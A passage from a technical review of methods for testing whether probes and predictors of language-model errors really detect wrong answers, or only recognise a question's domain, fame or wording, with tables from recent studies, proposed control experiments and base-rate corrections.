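An encoder captures more than the domain if it picks up how well known a person or place is. The prompts in Explain are identical except for the name, so the question-only AUROC of 0.694 must come from the names. Part of that signal is domain, because the names fall into categories such as music and sports. But a model is probably also more accurate about names that appear often in its training text, and an encoder trained on text may reflect how common a name is. Whether using popularity counts as a shortcut depends on the purpose. Popularity doesn't measure the model's state on a particular question, but it can help separate right from wrong answers within a domain.

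An encoder captures too little if it misses aspects of the question that a larger one would represent. An eight-billion-parameter model represents a question better than Sentence-BERT does, and a probe can use that representation to estimate how hard the question is. The difference between the two predictors would then reflect a better encoding of the question rather than information about the model's own abilities.

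In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility by replacing the small encoder with models of similar size to the base model. They gave the same questions to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and recorded the activations at the end of each question. For each model, they trained probes to predict its errors, one using its own activations and others using those of the other two models. They also used an eight-billion-parameter embedding model, which encodes text but doesn't answer questions.

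On three sets of factual questions, probes on a model's own activations were slightly better than probes on the embedding model, but for two of the three models they were no better than probes on another model's activations. On two sets of mathematics problems, they were no better than either. Much of the remainder attributed to the model's own state under the Approximate Question-side Effect could therefore come from a larger encoder, although nobody has made the comparison on exactly the same data.

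Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding a real difference. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so evidence that one model knew an answer also predicted success for the other. So they examined only the questions where the two models differed. On those questions, the probe on a model's own activations did better on all three factual datasets, but still not on mathematics.

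The advantage is small, ranging from 0.015 to 0.034 when averaged over layers and with a 32-billion-parameter model added as a competitor. The percentages printed beside these gains imply that probes on a model's own activations had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. Choosing the best layer raises the top of that range to about 0.59.

The selection also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. On these questions, one model is right exactly when the other is wrong, so any sign in the second model's activations that its answer is correct leads to the wrong prediction about the base model. The gap is still evidence that some information is specific to each model, but it overstates how much an operator would gain from reading the base model's own activations. That gain was close to zero on the full test sets.

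Ashuach and colleagues also stripped questions down to their names and nouns. This preserved a substantial part of the predictive performance on the factual questions and one of the two mathematics sets, so much of the signal that probes use seems to come from a question's topic. On GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems, stripping removed the signal, probably because difficulty there depends on how the quantities are related.

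A question-only control gives every answer to the same question the same score, so it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to that question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states can do so in models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Hidden states early in the reasoning added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but they could still separate a right from a wrong answer to the same question, which Bulut's probe could not do.

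### Predicting with and without the answer

Xiao and colleagues measured how much each part of the input helps a predictor. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B had answered MMLU questions correctly. One version received only the question, another also received the letter of the chosen option, and a third received the full response. They trained each version either on Llama's record alone or on the records of eight models, with the model's name in the prompt.

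| Input | AUROC, Llama's record | AUROC, eight models' records |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and option letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

None of these predictors had access to Llama's activations. Using the question alone achieves most of the best score's improvement over chance. Adding other models' records improves the score further because models tend to fail on the same questions.

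The gain from the option letter must come mainly from judging whether that particular option is right, because the letter carries almost no information about the question's subject or difficulty. Qwen can make this judgment when it can answer the question itself. This is the kind of error detection that abstention needs, and it requires no access to the base model's state. A correctness predictor that does no better than an outside model may therefore still be a good error detector.

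Xiao and colleagues also tested whether a model predicts its own errors better than another model predicts them. The table gives AUROCs for two large models, each fine-tuned to predict its own correctness and the other's.

| Predictor | Errors of | Question only | Question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
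| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen predicts errors better in every comparison, even when the errors are Llama's. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness, and that the stronger model simply predicts better.

The question-only figures are consistent with a small self-knowledge effect. If models had some self-knowledge, each should do relatively better on its own errors. Qwen's lead is 0.031 on its own errors and 0.006 on Llama's, a difference of 0.025. The same calculation gives 0.018 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.010 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. With about 3,500 test questions, none of these differences is clearly distinguishable from chance, but all three are in the same direction as the small advantage in *Masked by Consensus*.

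The pattern reverses when the predictor is also given the response. Qwen's lead over Llama is then 0.033 larger on Llama's errors than on Qwen's own, and for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the difference is 0.028. A likely reason is that when a model answers wrongly because it learned something false, the same false information affects its check of the answer. If an operator can run a second model, a different and stronger one is probably the better checker.

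A predictor may not even need to be trained on the base model's responses. One trained on the responses of eight models reached an AUROC of 0.876 on those of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model that was not one of the eight. A predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own responses reached 0.853.

### Controls for the answer text

A correctness predictor that uses the answer needs a control that uses it too. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of the visible answer text matched or beat hidden-state probes when models generated their own answers. It also found that rough automatic marking can create a probe signal that persists in transfer tests. A probe that beats a question-only predictor may therefore have learned only what is visible in the answer, or may have learned patterns in how the answers were marked.

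The same paper includes a task designed so that text alone doesn't help. An ant moves around a grid, and the model judges whether a proposed final position is correct. The wrong positions are correct endpoints of other paths, so a control given only the proposed position scores exactly 0.500. On short paths, a probe reached 0.70 and the margin in the model's own output reached 0.59, a difference that cannot come from the wording of the proposed answer.

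Most benchmarks lack this protection. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined 22 hallucination detection methods on six collections. Four of the collections supply ready-made right and wrong answers, and the wrong ones can differ in style. The paper's control measures how similar a hallucinated answer's wording is to the reference answer's, without using any language model. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal collection, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

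This is a check on the benchmark, since a deployed predictor would have no reference answer to compare with. Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag any method whose AUROC is less than 0.05 above the control's and attribute its performance to wording. That inference is too strong, because two scores can have the same AUROC but rank the answers differently. In a second, more convincing experiment, DRIFT, their own probe of how activations change between layers, scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but only 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself.

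On HaluBench, which has no answer text in the prompt, DRIFT and the older SAPLMA probe both reached an AUROC of 0.91. It is uncertain how much of this score could be explained by wording, because the preprint gives the control's AUROC as 0.77 in one place and about 0.50 in another. The preprint also states that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its results include scores of 0.78 and 0.39. These inconsistencies affect the preprint's claim that every method fails on RAGTruth, but not the HaluEval result.

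### Information that is available but perhaps unused

The controls so far compare whole predictors. An assessor can also examine a predictor's input features, starting by training a classifier on them to test whether they reveal the domain.

As with the JSON task in RAGTruth, a domain classifier's high accuracy shows only that domain information is available, not that the predictor uses it. Activations represent so much about a text that a domain classifier will nearly always succeed on them. Low accuracy is more informative, because a predictor can hardly rely on domains that a well-trained classifier cannot find in its features.

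Removing a feature and retraining comes closer to testing what the model uses. But as in the SQuAD experiment, one feature can carry several kinds of information, and correlated features can take its place.

Removing domain information from activations has a similar problem. A simple method is to subtract each domain's average activation vector. But if right and wrong answers have different activations, that average also depends on the domain's share of right answers, so subtracting it removes some evidence of correctness along with the domain information.

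### Changing one cue at a time

A cleaner test changes a single cue while keeping the answer and its correctness fixed. If the score changes, the predictor responds to the cue itself. The proposed design below applies this test to the SQuAD calibrator, with passage length as the cue.

The assessor takes a calibrator trained on SQuAD and NewsQA, and 1,000 new SQuAD questions with BERT's answers. The simplest change is to set the passage-length feature to NewsQA's average of 599 tokens for every question and leave the other six features unchanged. BERT's answers and probabilities stay the same by construction, so any change in the calibrator's score comes from the length feature. If the shift in score varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.10, 1,000 questions are enough to measure the average shift to within about 0.006.

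This artificial change produces some combinations of features that real passages might never have, so the assessor should also pad the passages themselves. Paragraphs from other SQuAD articles can bring each passage up to 599 tokens, provided they don't contain another plausible answer. The assessor then reruns BERT, keeps the questions for which its answer doesn't change, and compares the scores before and after padding. To control for the effect of changing the text at all, the assessor replaces one irrelevant sentence with another of the same length in a second set of passages.

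Padding may make questions harder, which would justify a somewhat lower score. The assessor can check this by measuring BERT's accuracy on all the padded questions, including those where its answer changed. Suppose accuracy falls from 81% to 76%, while the average score falls from 0.81 to 0.50. Added difficulty would then justify only 5 points of the 31-point drop in the score.

The remaining drop could occur because the calibrator treats long passages as a sign of NewsQA, or because it learned within each dataset that long passages are harder and applies that rule too strongly. To distinguish these explanations, the assessor retrains the calibrator with the base rates swapped, randomly discarding correct SQuAD answers and wrong NewsQA answers until about 40% of the SQuAD answers and 80% of the NewsQA answers are correct. This changes the base-rate term in the log-odds identity but not the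 likelihood term. From 1,600 training questions per dataset, about 500 would remain for SQuAD and 800 for NewsQA, so the assessor should also retrain the unswapped calibrator on samples of the same size.

| Change to the SQuAD questions | If length signals the domain | If length signals difficulty | If length is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length feature set to 599 | Score falls | Score falls | No change |
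| The same, with base rates swapped in training | Score rises | Score falls | No change |

A calibrator that uses length in both ways will fall between the first two columns. The assessor should report the shift separately for right and wrong answers. The assessor should also report the share of right answers that drop below the system's threshold, since users would no longer receive them.

Probes on language models need more care because they have no separate length feature, and any change to the prompt alters all the activations. A suitable cue for RAGTruth would be the format of the business records, which the assessor could rewrite from JSON into plain sentences with the same facts. The assessor should then feed the original answer back to the model instead of generating a new one, so that the answer stays fixed. Question type is a poor choice because turning an open question into one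 with two options changes the chance of a correct answer.

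## Fourth test: domains the predictor has never seen

The fourth test applies the predictor to a domain that was absent from its training data. This changes all the cues at once, including those the assessor would not have thought to change individually. A predictor that has only memorized the base rate of each training domain has no base rate for the new one and no way to rank the answers within it.

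### How to leave a domain out

Suppose the assessor has labelled answers from six domains. Leave-one-domain-out testing then works as follows:

1. Set one domain aside and train the predictor on the other five.
2. Use only those five domains to make any further choices, such as which layer of activations to read or where to put the threshold.
3. Score the answers in the sixth domain, then record their average score, the base model's accuracy and the AUROC.
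4. Repeat the procedure for each of the other domains.

Each test set contains a single domain, so the AUROC is within-domain. The assessor should not pool scores across the six rounds, because each round uses a different predictor and their scales may not match.

Two comparisons help interpret the result. The first is with a predictor trained on other questions from the new domain. If that predictor also performs at chance, its features probably contain little usable information about errors there, and the failed transfer does not show whether the transferred predictor only recognizes domains. The second is with MaxProb, and if it ranks the new domain's answers as well as the transferred predictor does, training on the other domains has not improved the ranking.

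The held-out domain should also differ substantially from the training domains. Leaving out SearchQA while training on TriviaQA is an easy test because their passages come from similar sources, so the assessor should also leave out whole groups of similar datasets.

In this test, an unfamiliar domain is one that the predictor has not seen. In the SQuAD experiment, "unfamiliar" meant unlike BERT's training data, but that definition is hard to apply to a large language model because usually only its developer knows exactly what it was trained on.

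### What can happen to the scores

In the best case, the predictor still ranks answers well on the new domain, with an AUROC well above 0.5 and close to that of a predictor trained there. It has then learned an error signal that transfers. Its average score may still be too high or too low there, which would make the old threshold unsuitable.

A second possibility is that all the scores drop together, as an unfamiliarity score would, even if the base model does well on the new domain. The scores can still have an AUROC above 0.5, so the problem is visible only in the average score.

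Third, the AUROC may fall to chance without a general drop in the scores. In that case, the predictor has relied on error cues that work only in its training domains. If a cue reverses in the new domain, as question length may between SQuAD and HotpotQA, the AUROC can fall below 0.5.

This third possibility is why poor transfer alone doesn't prove domain recognition. A predictor trained on only one dataset can't have learned how accuracy differs between datasets. If its AUROC is 0.8 on that dataset and 0.5 on another, the signal that separated right from wrong answers on the first doesn't work on the second, but that signal may have been a cue to the question's subject. Labels can also change between datasets. When transfer from RAGTruth to SQuAD was near chance, for instance, the definition of an error had changed and the task shortcut was gone.

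The assessor needs both the AUROC and the average score, because a general drop in the scores doesn't change the AUROC and shuffling the scores among the answers doesn't change the average.

### Crossing familiarity with difficulty

The most informative design uses four kinds of domain: familiar and easy, familiar and hard, unfamiliar and easy, and unfamiliar and hard. The table gives invented figures for a base model that answers 80% of questions correctly in the easy domains and 40% in the hard ones. The first four columns contain average scores, and the last two contain within-domain AUROCs.

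| What the predictor has learned | Familiar, easy | Familiar, hard | Unfamiliar, easy | Unfamiliar, hard | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferable error signal | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Unfamiliarity only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Base rates of the training domains | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Error cues specific to the training domains | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

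(The 0.60 in the last two rows assumes that the new domains resemble the easy and hard training domains equally. Otherwise, the average could be anywhere between 0.40 and 0.80.)

A transferable error signal and an unfamiliarity score differ most in the unfamiliar but easy domain, where they average 0.75 and 0.30. In the unfamiliar and hard domain, both averages are below 0.5. A system with its threshold at 0.5 would withhold most answers there using either score, so the unfamiliarity score would look like a competent error detector. In the easy domain, a system using the unfamiliarity score would withhold most of the 800 correct answers in every 1,000.

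Most benchmarks leave out unfamiliar domains that are no harder for the model than the familiar one. In the SQuAD experiment, BERT was less accurate on all five other datasets than on SQuAD, so every unfamiliar dataset was also harder. RelationExtraction, the template-question dataset from the first test, would have been a suitable addition.

Suitable datasets already exist for language models. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) selected datasets of different difficulty in three fields. They used TriviaQA (easy) and SimpleQA (hard) for factual knowledge; GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME, from easiest to hardest, for mathematics; and MMLU and the harder GPQA for general exams. An assessor could train a predictor on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, then test it on GSM8K as the unfamiliar easy domain and AIME as the unfamiliar hard one. Repeating the experiment with the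 fields swapped would show whether the result depends on something specific to mathematics.

Difficulty depends on the model and the prompt, so the assessor must measure it with the base model and prompt that the system will use. GSM8K was the easiest mathematics set in Yang and colleagues' study, but the six models in *No Answer Needed*, which were not specially prompted to reason, solved only 11% to 44% of its problems. One dataset of each kind is too few, since any two datasets differ in more than familiarity and difficulty. With three or four of each kind, the assessor can check whether the pattern holds across datasets.

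### Probes trained on trivia questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probes on TriviaQA without its passages and tested them on five other sets of questions. Three of these sets each ask for one kind of fact: the country a city is in, a notable person's birth year, or the country that won an Olympic event. The other two are simple arithmetic ("What is 5 plus 2?") and GSM8K's word problems. The researchers also used only TriviaQA to choose which layer to probe in each model, so they used none of the other sets to build the probes.

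Two question-only predictors trained on TriviaQA served as a comparison. Both represented the question as 3,072 numbers from an OpenAI text encoder. One was a logistic regression and the other used boosted decision trees, which can learn more complicated patterns. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

| Test set | Probe | Question text, logistic regression | Question text, decision trees |
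|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, new questions | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The question-only predictors do better than the probe on TriviaQA and worse on every other dataset except GSM8K, where no method works well. The decision trees score highest on TriviaQA and usually lowest elsewhere, so choosing a predictor by its TriviaQA score alone would select the one that transfers worst. This gap suggests that the trees learned patterns peculiar to TriviaQA.

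Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a transferable signal missing from the question's text. However, the comparison is not quite fair, because the probe is the simplest of the three classifiers. It uses only the difference between two average vectors, while the other two can fit more detail in the training data. Training a probe of the same design on the text encoder's numbers would show how much of the advantage comes from the activations. Another language model's activations may also work nearly as well as the base model's own, as *Masked by Consensus* found.

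Some models occasionally answered "I don't know", which the researchers marked as wrong. Those questions had especially low probe scores. The AUROCs therefore include some errors that an abstention system could catch without a probe.

The same experiment shows why a good AUROC isn't enough. The researchers turned each probe into a classifier by choosing a threshold on TriviaQA, then measured the classifier's accuracy on the other sets. On GSM8K, this accuracy was between 0.500 and 0.503 for all six models, although the models' own accuracy ranged from 11% to 44%. A classifier that gave every question the same verdict could only produce these figures if right and wrong answers counted equally in the test, so an accuracy of 0.50 means that the threshold worked no better than chance.

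For Ministral 8B, the classifier's accuracy on the city questions was also 0.500, even though the probe's AUROC was 0.840. The probe ranked the questions well, but practically all the scores must have been on the same side of the threshold, so a system using the classifier would have shown either every answer or none. With a direction and threshold learned from city questions, accuracy was 0.774. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on simple arithmetic was 0.520 and the AUROC was 0.835.

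The arithmetic questions were new to the probe, and the models answered most of them correctly, so this set comes close to the unfamiliar but easy case. The probe's average score would show whether it treated the sums as likely successes or as suspicious inputs. Its accuracy can't show this, because when right and wrong answers are weighted equally, accuracy is 0.50 whether the probe accepts every sum or rejects every sum.

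The ranking also fails on GSM8K, where the average AUROC is 0.56. Training on more TriviaQA questions didn't help, and choosing the best layer for GSM8K only raised the average to 0.62. Probes trained on GSM8K itself had accuracies between 0.65 and 0.67, so the activations do contain some information about GSM8K errors that the TriviaQA probe doesn't pick up. This is the pattern expected if error cues are specific to the training domain.

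### Which features transfer

The choice of features can matter more on a new domain than on the one the predictor was trained on. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of features under the same conditions, using seven datasets in three formats: short answers (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA), and multiple choice (CommonsenseQA and ARC). For each dataset and kind of feature, they trained a linear probe to predict whether the model's answer was right.

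The table gives average AUROCs for six of the features. The first column averages over five models, while the other two come from Qwen3-8B only, so the last two columns can be compared most reliably.

| Feature | Same dataset | Different dataset, same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state, last token and layer | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
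| Share of attention given to the prompt | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Ten highest probabilities | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Highest probability | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Internal Variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

(The probabilities are averages over the words or word pieces of the answer.)

Hidden states (the model's internal activations) and attention do best when the probe is tested on the dataset it was trained on. Their performance drops slightly on a different dataset in the same format and sharply when the format changes. The attention feature then falls nearly to chance, perhaps because it depends on the answer's length and the prompt's layout.

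Internal Variance starts lower and hardly changes. It consists of only three numbers. Two measure how much the model's representation of the answer varies from layer to layer, and the third is the entropy of its output probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many next words. With so few inputs, a probe can learn little about what a particular dataset looks like.

Srey and colleagues conclude that structured features based on probabilities and on variation between layers are more robust than raw hidden states. Their figures support this for Internal Variance but not for the ten highest probabilities, which do worse than the averaged hidden state in both transfer columns. The features' ranking also changed substantially when the researchers repeated the experiment with a Gemma model. Each test set had only about 200 questions, so small differences between features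 are unreliable.

A cue can also reverse between datasets. A linear probe on a single number can only learn whether higher or lower values indicate a correct answer, so if that direction flips in the test dataset, an AUROC of 0.7 becomes 0.3. Srey and colleagues found roughly reversed rankings when they trained probes on different datasets and tested them on the same one. Probes using only entropy had an average AUROC of 0.39 on different datasets in the same format and 0.42 across formats.

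A further experiment tested a hidden-state probe trained on 256 factual claims from biographies written by Qwen3-8B. The probe's AUROC was 0.78 on other claims from the same set and averaged 0.62 over eight new sets on subjects such as films, cities and inventions. Entropy, used as a score without any training, did worse than the probe on the original set, with an AUROC of 0.67, but better on the new sets, with 0.68.

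One of the eight new sets also consisted of biographies and used nearly the same prompt, yet the probe's AUROC there was only 0.65, so a change of domain can't explain the drop. The two sets covered different people, and the share of correct claims was 33% in the first and 67% in the second. The judge model also used reference texts to check the first set but not the others. A probe trained on the first set may have partly learned which claims the reference texts happened to support.

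Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, kept the hidden states and added other features to them. They trained random forests on 4,096 activations from a middle layer of Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B, then added four or five measures based on output probabilities and entropy. They call these measures "data-agnostic" because their calculation doesn't depend on the dataset's content. The six datasets are one multiple-choice set and one short-answer set each for factual questions, reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning.

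| Model and answer format | Hidden states | With added features |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, multiple choice | 0.580 | 0.585 |
| Mistral-7B, multiple choice | 0.676 | 0.703 |
| Llama-2-7B, short answers | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Mistral-7B, short answers | 0.659 | 0.696 |

(Each figure is an average AUROC over the six ways to train on one dataset and test on another in the same format.)

The added features usually but not always help. With Llama-2-7B, the score of a predictor trained on RACE, a reading comprehension set, and tested on SWAG, a commonsense set, fell from 0.534 to 0.514 when the features were added. Ha and Vo found that the random forest sometimes gave the added features little weight compared with the thousands of activations. Keeping only the 300 activations most correlated with correctness increased the benefit in many cases, but it could not guarantee an improvement because the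 selection used the training dataset.

The comparison also doesn't show how the probability features would do without hidden states. The experiment with biographies suggests they might do as well or better on a new domain, so an assessor should include that control.

### Training on several datasets at once

A predictor trained on one dataset may learn cues that don't transfer, and a natural remedy is to train on many. In 2024, Liu and colleagues proposed training one probe on datasets from many tasks and domains to find a single "truthfulness hyperplane", a boundary in activation space that would separate true from false answers in every domain. According to Ha and Vo, the approach generalized fairly well but required a lot of additional data.

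Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested a smaller version by leaving one dataset out at a time. They gave the models ready-made right and wrong answers instead of using the models' own. For the five instruction-tuned models, a probe trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on three datasets and testing on the fourth raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91. For three older GPT-2 models, the gain was at most 0.05.

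TruthfulQA is an unusual starting point, however, because its questions invite common misconceptions. Part of the gain may come from adding a dataset that is more like the test set. For example, SciQ is available for training when CommonsenseQA is tested, and vice versa. Joint training would need to beat training on the best single dataset, not just on TruthfulQA, to show that variety itself helps.

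Ha and Vo's results allow this comparison on a small scale. They trained on two datasets and tested on a third, with two models and two answer formats, which gives 12 cases. Training on both datasets changed the AUROC by between −0.036 and +0.019 compared with training on the better one alone, and the average change was almost zero. Training on many datasets could still help, since two is very few and the better one is only known in hindsight. But a second dataset may help only because it is more suitable than the first.

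Cho and colleagues also tested the TruthfulQA probe on HaluEval, where its AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.47. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. They interpret this as evidence that the correctness signal was present but pointed in another direction. But the new probe may have learned how the wrong answers were written, since wording alone was almost enough to separate HaluEval's right and wrong answers in the *PARALLAX* study. If so, we shouldn't expect a probe that learned a real error signal from another dataset to reach 0.99 on HaluEval, although this doesn't explain why the TruthfulQA probe's ranking reversed.

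In a harder test of many-dataset training, Srey and colleagues trained probes on about 7,000 short answers from all seven of their datasets and applied them to claims in longer texts. The best of these probes were among the strongest methods on average with Qwen3-8B. With Gemma and Llama models, scores that need no training were often as good or better, and some probes were close to chance on individual subjects.

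Training on several datasets also brings back the confound from the first test, because the probe can learn which datasets the base model makes more errors on. That alone may raise the probe's pooled AUROC on those datasets, but it can't raise the AUROC within a dataset not used in training.

### From TriviaQA to Natural Questions

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested a complete abstention system on a new dataset. Qwen3-14B answered questions without supporting text. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model to read a question and a proposed answer and estimate the probability that the answer was right. They trained this copy on 2,000 TriviaQA questions with four proposed answers each, and adjusted its probabilities using another 500 questions. The system showed an answer if the estimate was above a threshold,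 which was 0.65 or 0.85 in the main tests.

For comparison, they asked the original model whether each answer was true and adjusted its probabilities in the same way. On new TriviaQA questions, the trained selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among the answers shown from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per 1,000 questions, the selector showed roughly 264 right and 45 wrong answers, compared with 156 right and 46 wrong for the original model. Because all the questions come from TriviaQA, the selector can't have achieved this by recognizing datasets, though it may have recognized easier subjects.

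The researchers then applied the same system, without adjusting it, to 500 questions from Natural Questions. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earned 0.15 points, a wrong one lost 0.85, and abstaining earned nothing. A system therefore gains points overall only if the share of its shown answers that are right exceeds the threshold. The trained selector scored higher than selecting by the original model's confidence, but its average score over the two thresholds was still below zero, so never answering would have been better.

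A negative score means that, for at least one threshold, the system showed answers that were less accurate than its probabilities implied. We would expect a strong unfamiliarity score to withhold most of the new questions and end up near zero. The selector's estimates were too high for the new dataset, though part of the gap may come from the marking, since Terven and colleagues required an exact match with a listed answer and would have counted some valid answers as wrong.

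The points don't show whether the ranking transferred. If a system's shown answers are less accurate than the threshold requires, it can lose fewer points just by answering less often. The trained selector's advantage over the original confidence could therefore come from better ranking, answering less often, or both. Distinguishing these requires the AUROC and the coverage on Natural Questions.

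### A general error signal or similar questions?

Predictors transfer best between datasets with similar tasks. In Ha and Vo's experiments, hidden-state predictors had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.79 when transferred between factual questions and reading comprehension, but only 0.52 to 0.66 when the transfer involved commonsense questions. Srey and colleagues found a similar gap between transfer within the same format and transfer across formats. The probe that still reached 0.70 on new ParaRel domains in the third test had been transferred only between short factual questions.

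The TriviaQA probe fits this pattern. Questions about cities, birth years and medals all ask the model to recall a fact about a named entity, as most trivia questions do. Models know more about famous people and places, which may affect accuracy on all of these datasets. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest probe scores. A probe that responds to fame would work on all of these datasets but be of little use on GSM8K, where the names in a problem don't affect its difficulty.

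The average AUROC of 0.83 on simple arithmetic is the best evidence in this experiment for a broader signal, because fame can't explain it. But sums with large numbers are both harder and rarer in ordinary text than sums like 5 plus 2, so a probe that measures how familiar the question is to the base model could also rank them well. The signal would then be broad, but it would reflect unfamiliarity, which happens to match difficulty within these datasets. Internal Variance is a second candidate for a general signal, though tests on more models are needed to confirm that it is stable across formats.

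The evidence so far therefore supports an error signal that works across many factual questions, but not across every kind of question. Such a signal is useful to an operator whose new questions also ask for facts, even if it mainly measures how famous the subject is. In that case, though, it would tend to miss wrong answers about famous people and flag right answers about obscure places.

An assessor could use the city questions to measure the role of fame. They could first use each city's population as a confidence score and compute its AUROC, then group cities of similar population and compute the probe's AUROC within each group. If the probe's AUROC stays near 0.84 within groups, it has learned much more than which cities are large. If it falls close to 0.5, the probe transfers from TriviaQA to cities mostly because both contain famous and obscure names.

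## When a domain's accuracy changes, and how to train for it

A predictor that has learned a domain's base rate will keep applying it after the rate has changed. The resulting error is easy to calculate if the evidence about individual answers is as strong as before.

### Correcting a single score

Suppose developers trained a correctness predictor on data where 45% of the base model's answers were right, and it gives a new answer a 0.70 probability of being right. The odds that the answer is right are 0.45/0.55 = 0.82 without its features and 0.70/0.30 = 2.33 with them. By the log-odds identity, those features must be 2.33/0.82 = 2.85 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones.

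In a domain with a different base rate, the correction replaces the old rate and leaves the factor of 2.85 alone:

corrected logit = logit(0.70) − logit(0.45) + logit(new base rate)

The first two terms add up to 0.847 + 0.201 = 1.048. If the base model gets 18% of answers right in the new domain, the last term is −1.516, the total is −0.468, and the corrected probability is about 0.39. If it gets 80% right, the last term is 1.386, the total is 2.434, and the corrected probability is about 0.92.

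The correction adds the same constant to the log-odds of every answer in a domain, so the within-domain AUROC stays the same. But a fixed threshold on the uncorrected score fails across domains. To show only answers with at least a 70% chance of being right, an operator would need a threshold of 0.90 in the 18% domain and 0.32 in the 80% domain. Uncorrected scores can also misorder answers from different domains. An answer that scores 0.70 in the 18% domain ranks above one that scores 0.50 in the 80% domain, but their corrected probabilities are 0.39 and 0.83.

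This calculation assumes that the predictor has fully learned the 45% base rate. If it was trained on several domains that it can't reliably tell apart, it will have learned only part of each domain's base rate, and the right amount to subtract is unknown.

### What changes a base rate

A new user population can change overall accuracy even if the system stays the same. In the MMLU example from the first test, the base model got 34% of abstract algebra questions right and 68% of anatomy questions. If algebra's share of the questions rises from 20% to 80%, overall accuracy falls from 61% to 41%, even though accuracy within each subject is unchanged. A predictor that already recognizes the two subjects needs no correction here, and lowering all its scores would count the change twice. The operator therefore has to find out whether accuracy changed within subjects or only overall.

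Updating the base model can change which domains it answers most accurately. When Kamath and colleagues added 2,000 SearchQA questions to BERT's training data, its accuracy rose from 18% to 60% on SearchQA and from 48% to 57% on TriviaQA, but hardly changed on HotpotQA and NewsQA. SearchQA went from the hardest of the five unfamiliar datasets to the easiest, so a predictor trained on the old BERT's correct and incorrect answers would rank the new BERT's SearchQA answers near the bottom instead of near the top.

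An update also changes the base model's probabilities and the kinds of mistakes it makes, so the evidence is unlikely to keep exactly the same strength. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) tested a predictor of AI agents' success and failure on models left out of the predictor's training, then corrected the scores using each new model's true outcome rate. The correction reduced the pooled calibration gap from 0.106 to 0.042 for failure predictions, but only from 0.019 to 0.017 for success predictions. Some models remained badly miscalibrated, with three gaps for individual models still above 0.10, and the spread between models' failure gaps stayed at 0.16.

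A changed marking rule can also raise or lower accuracy, and it may make a high score stronger evidence that an answer is right. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are right, and a predictor gives a high score to 30 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. High-scoring answers are then right 67% of the time. A more lenient rule now accepts 10 of those 15 wrong answers as valid alternatives, and none of the low-scoring ones. Accuracy rises to 50%. Correcting only for that rise would give an estimate of 75% for the high-scoring answers, but 89% of them are right, because the old rule had wrongly counted confident answers as errors. The error samples from the SQuAD experiment suggest that this is realistic, since many of the confident answers marked wrong on TriviaQA were valid.

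### Balanced and reversed test sets

A test set drawn from the same datasets as the training data usually has the same base rates, so it can't reveal this problem. An assessor can simulate a change by resampling labelled answers, without retraining anything:

1. In each domain, keep all the answers with the rarer outcome and randomly discard others until half the answers are right.
2. Reduce the domains to equal size if the original test set had equal sizes.
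3. Recompute the pooled AUROC, and apply the system's old threshold to see how many wrong answers it would show.
4. Draw a second sample in which the domains' original accuracies are swapped, and repeat the measurements.

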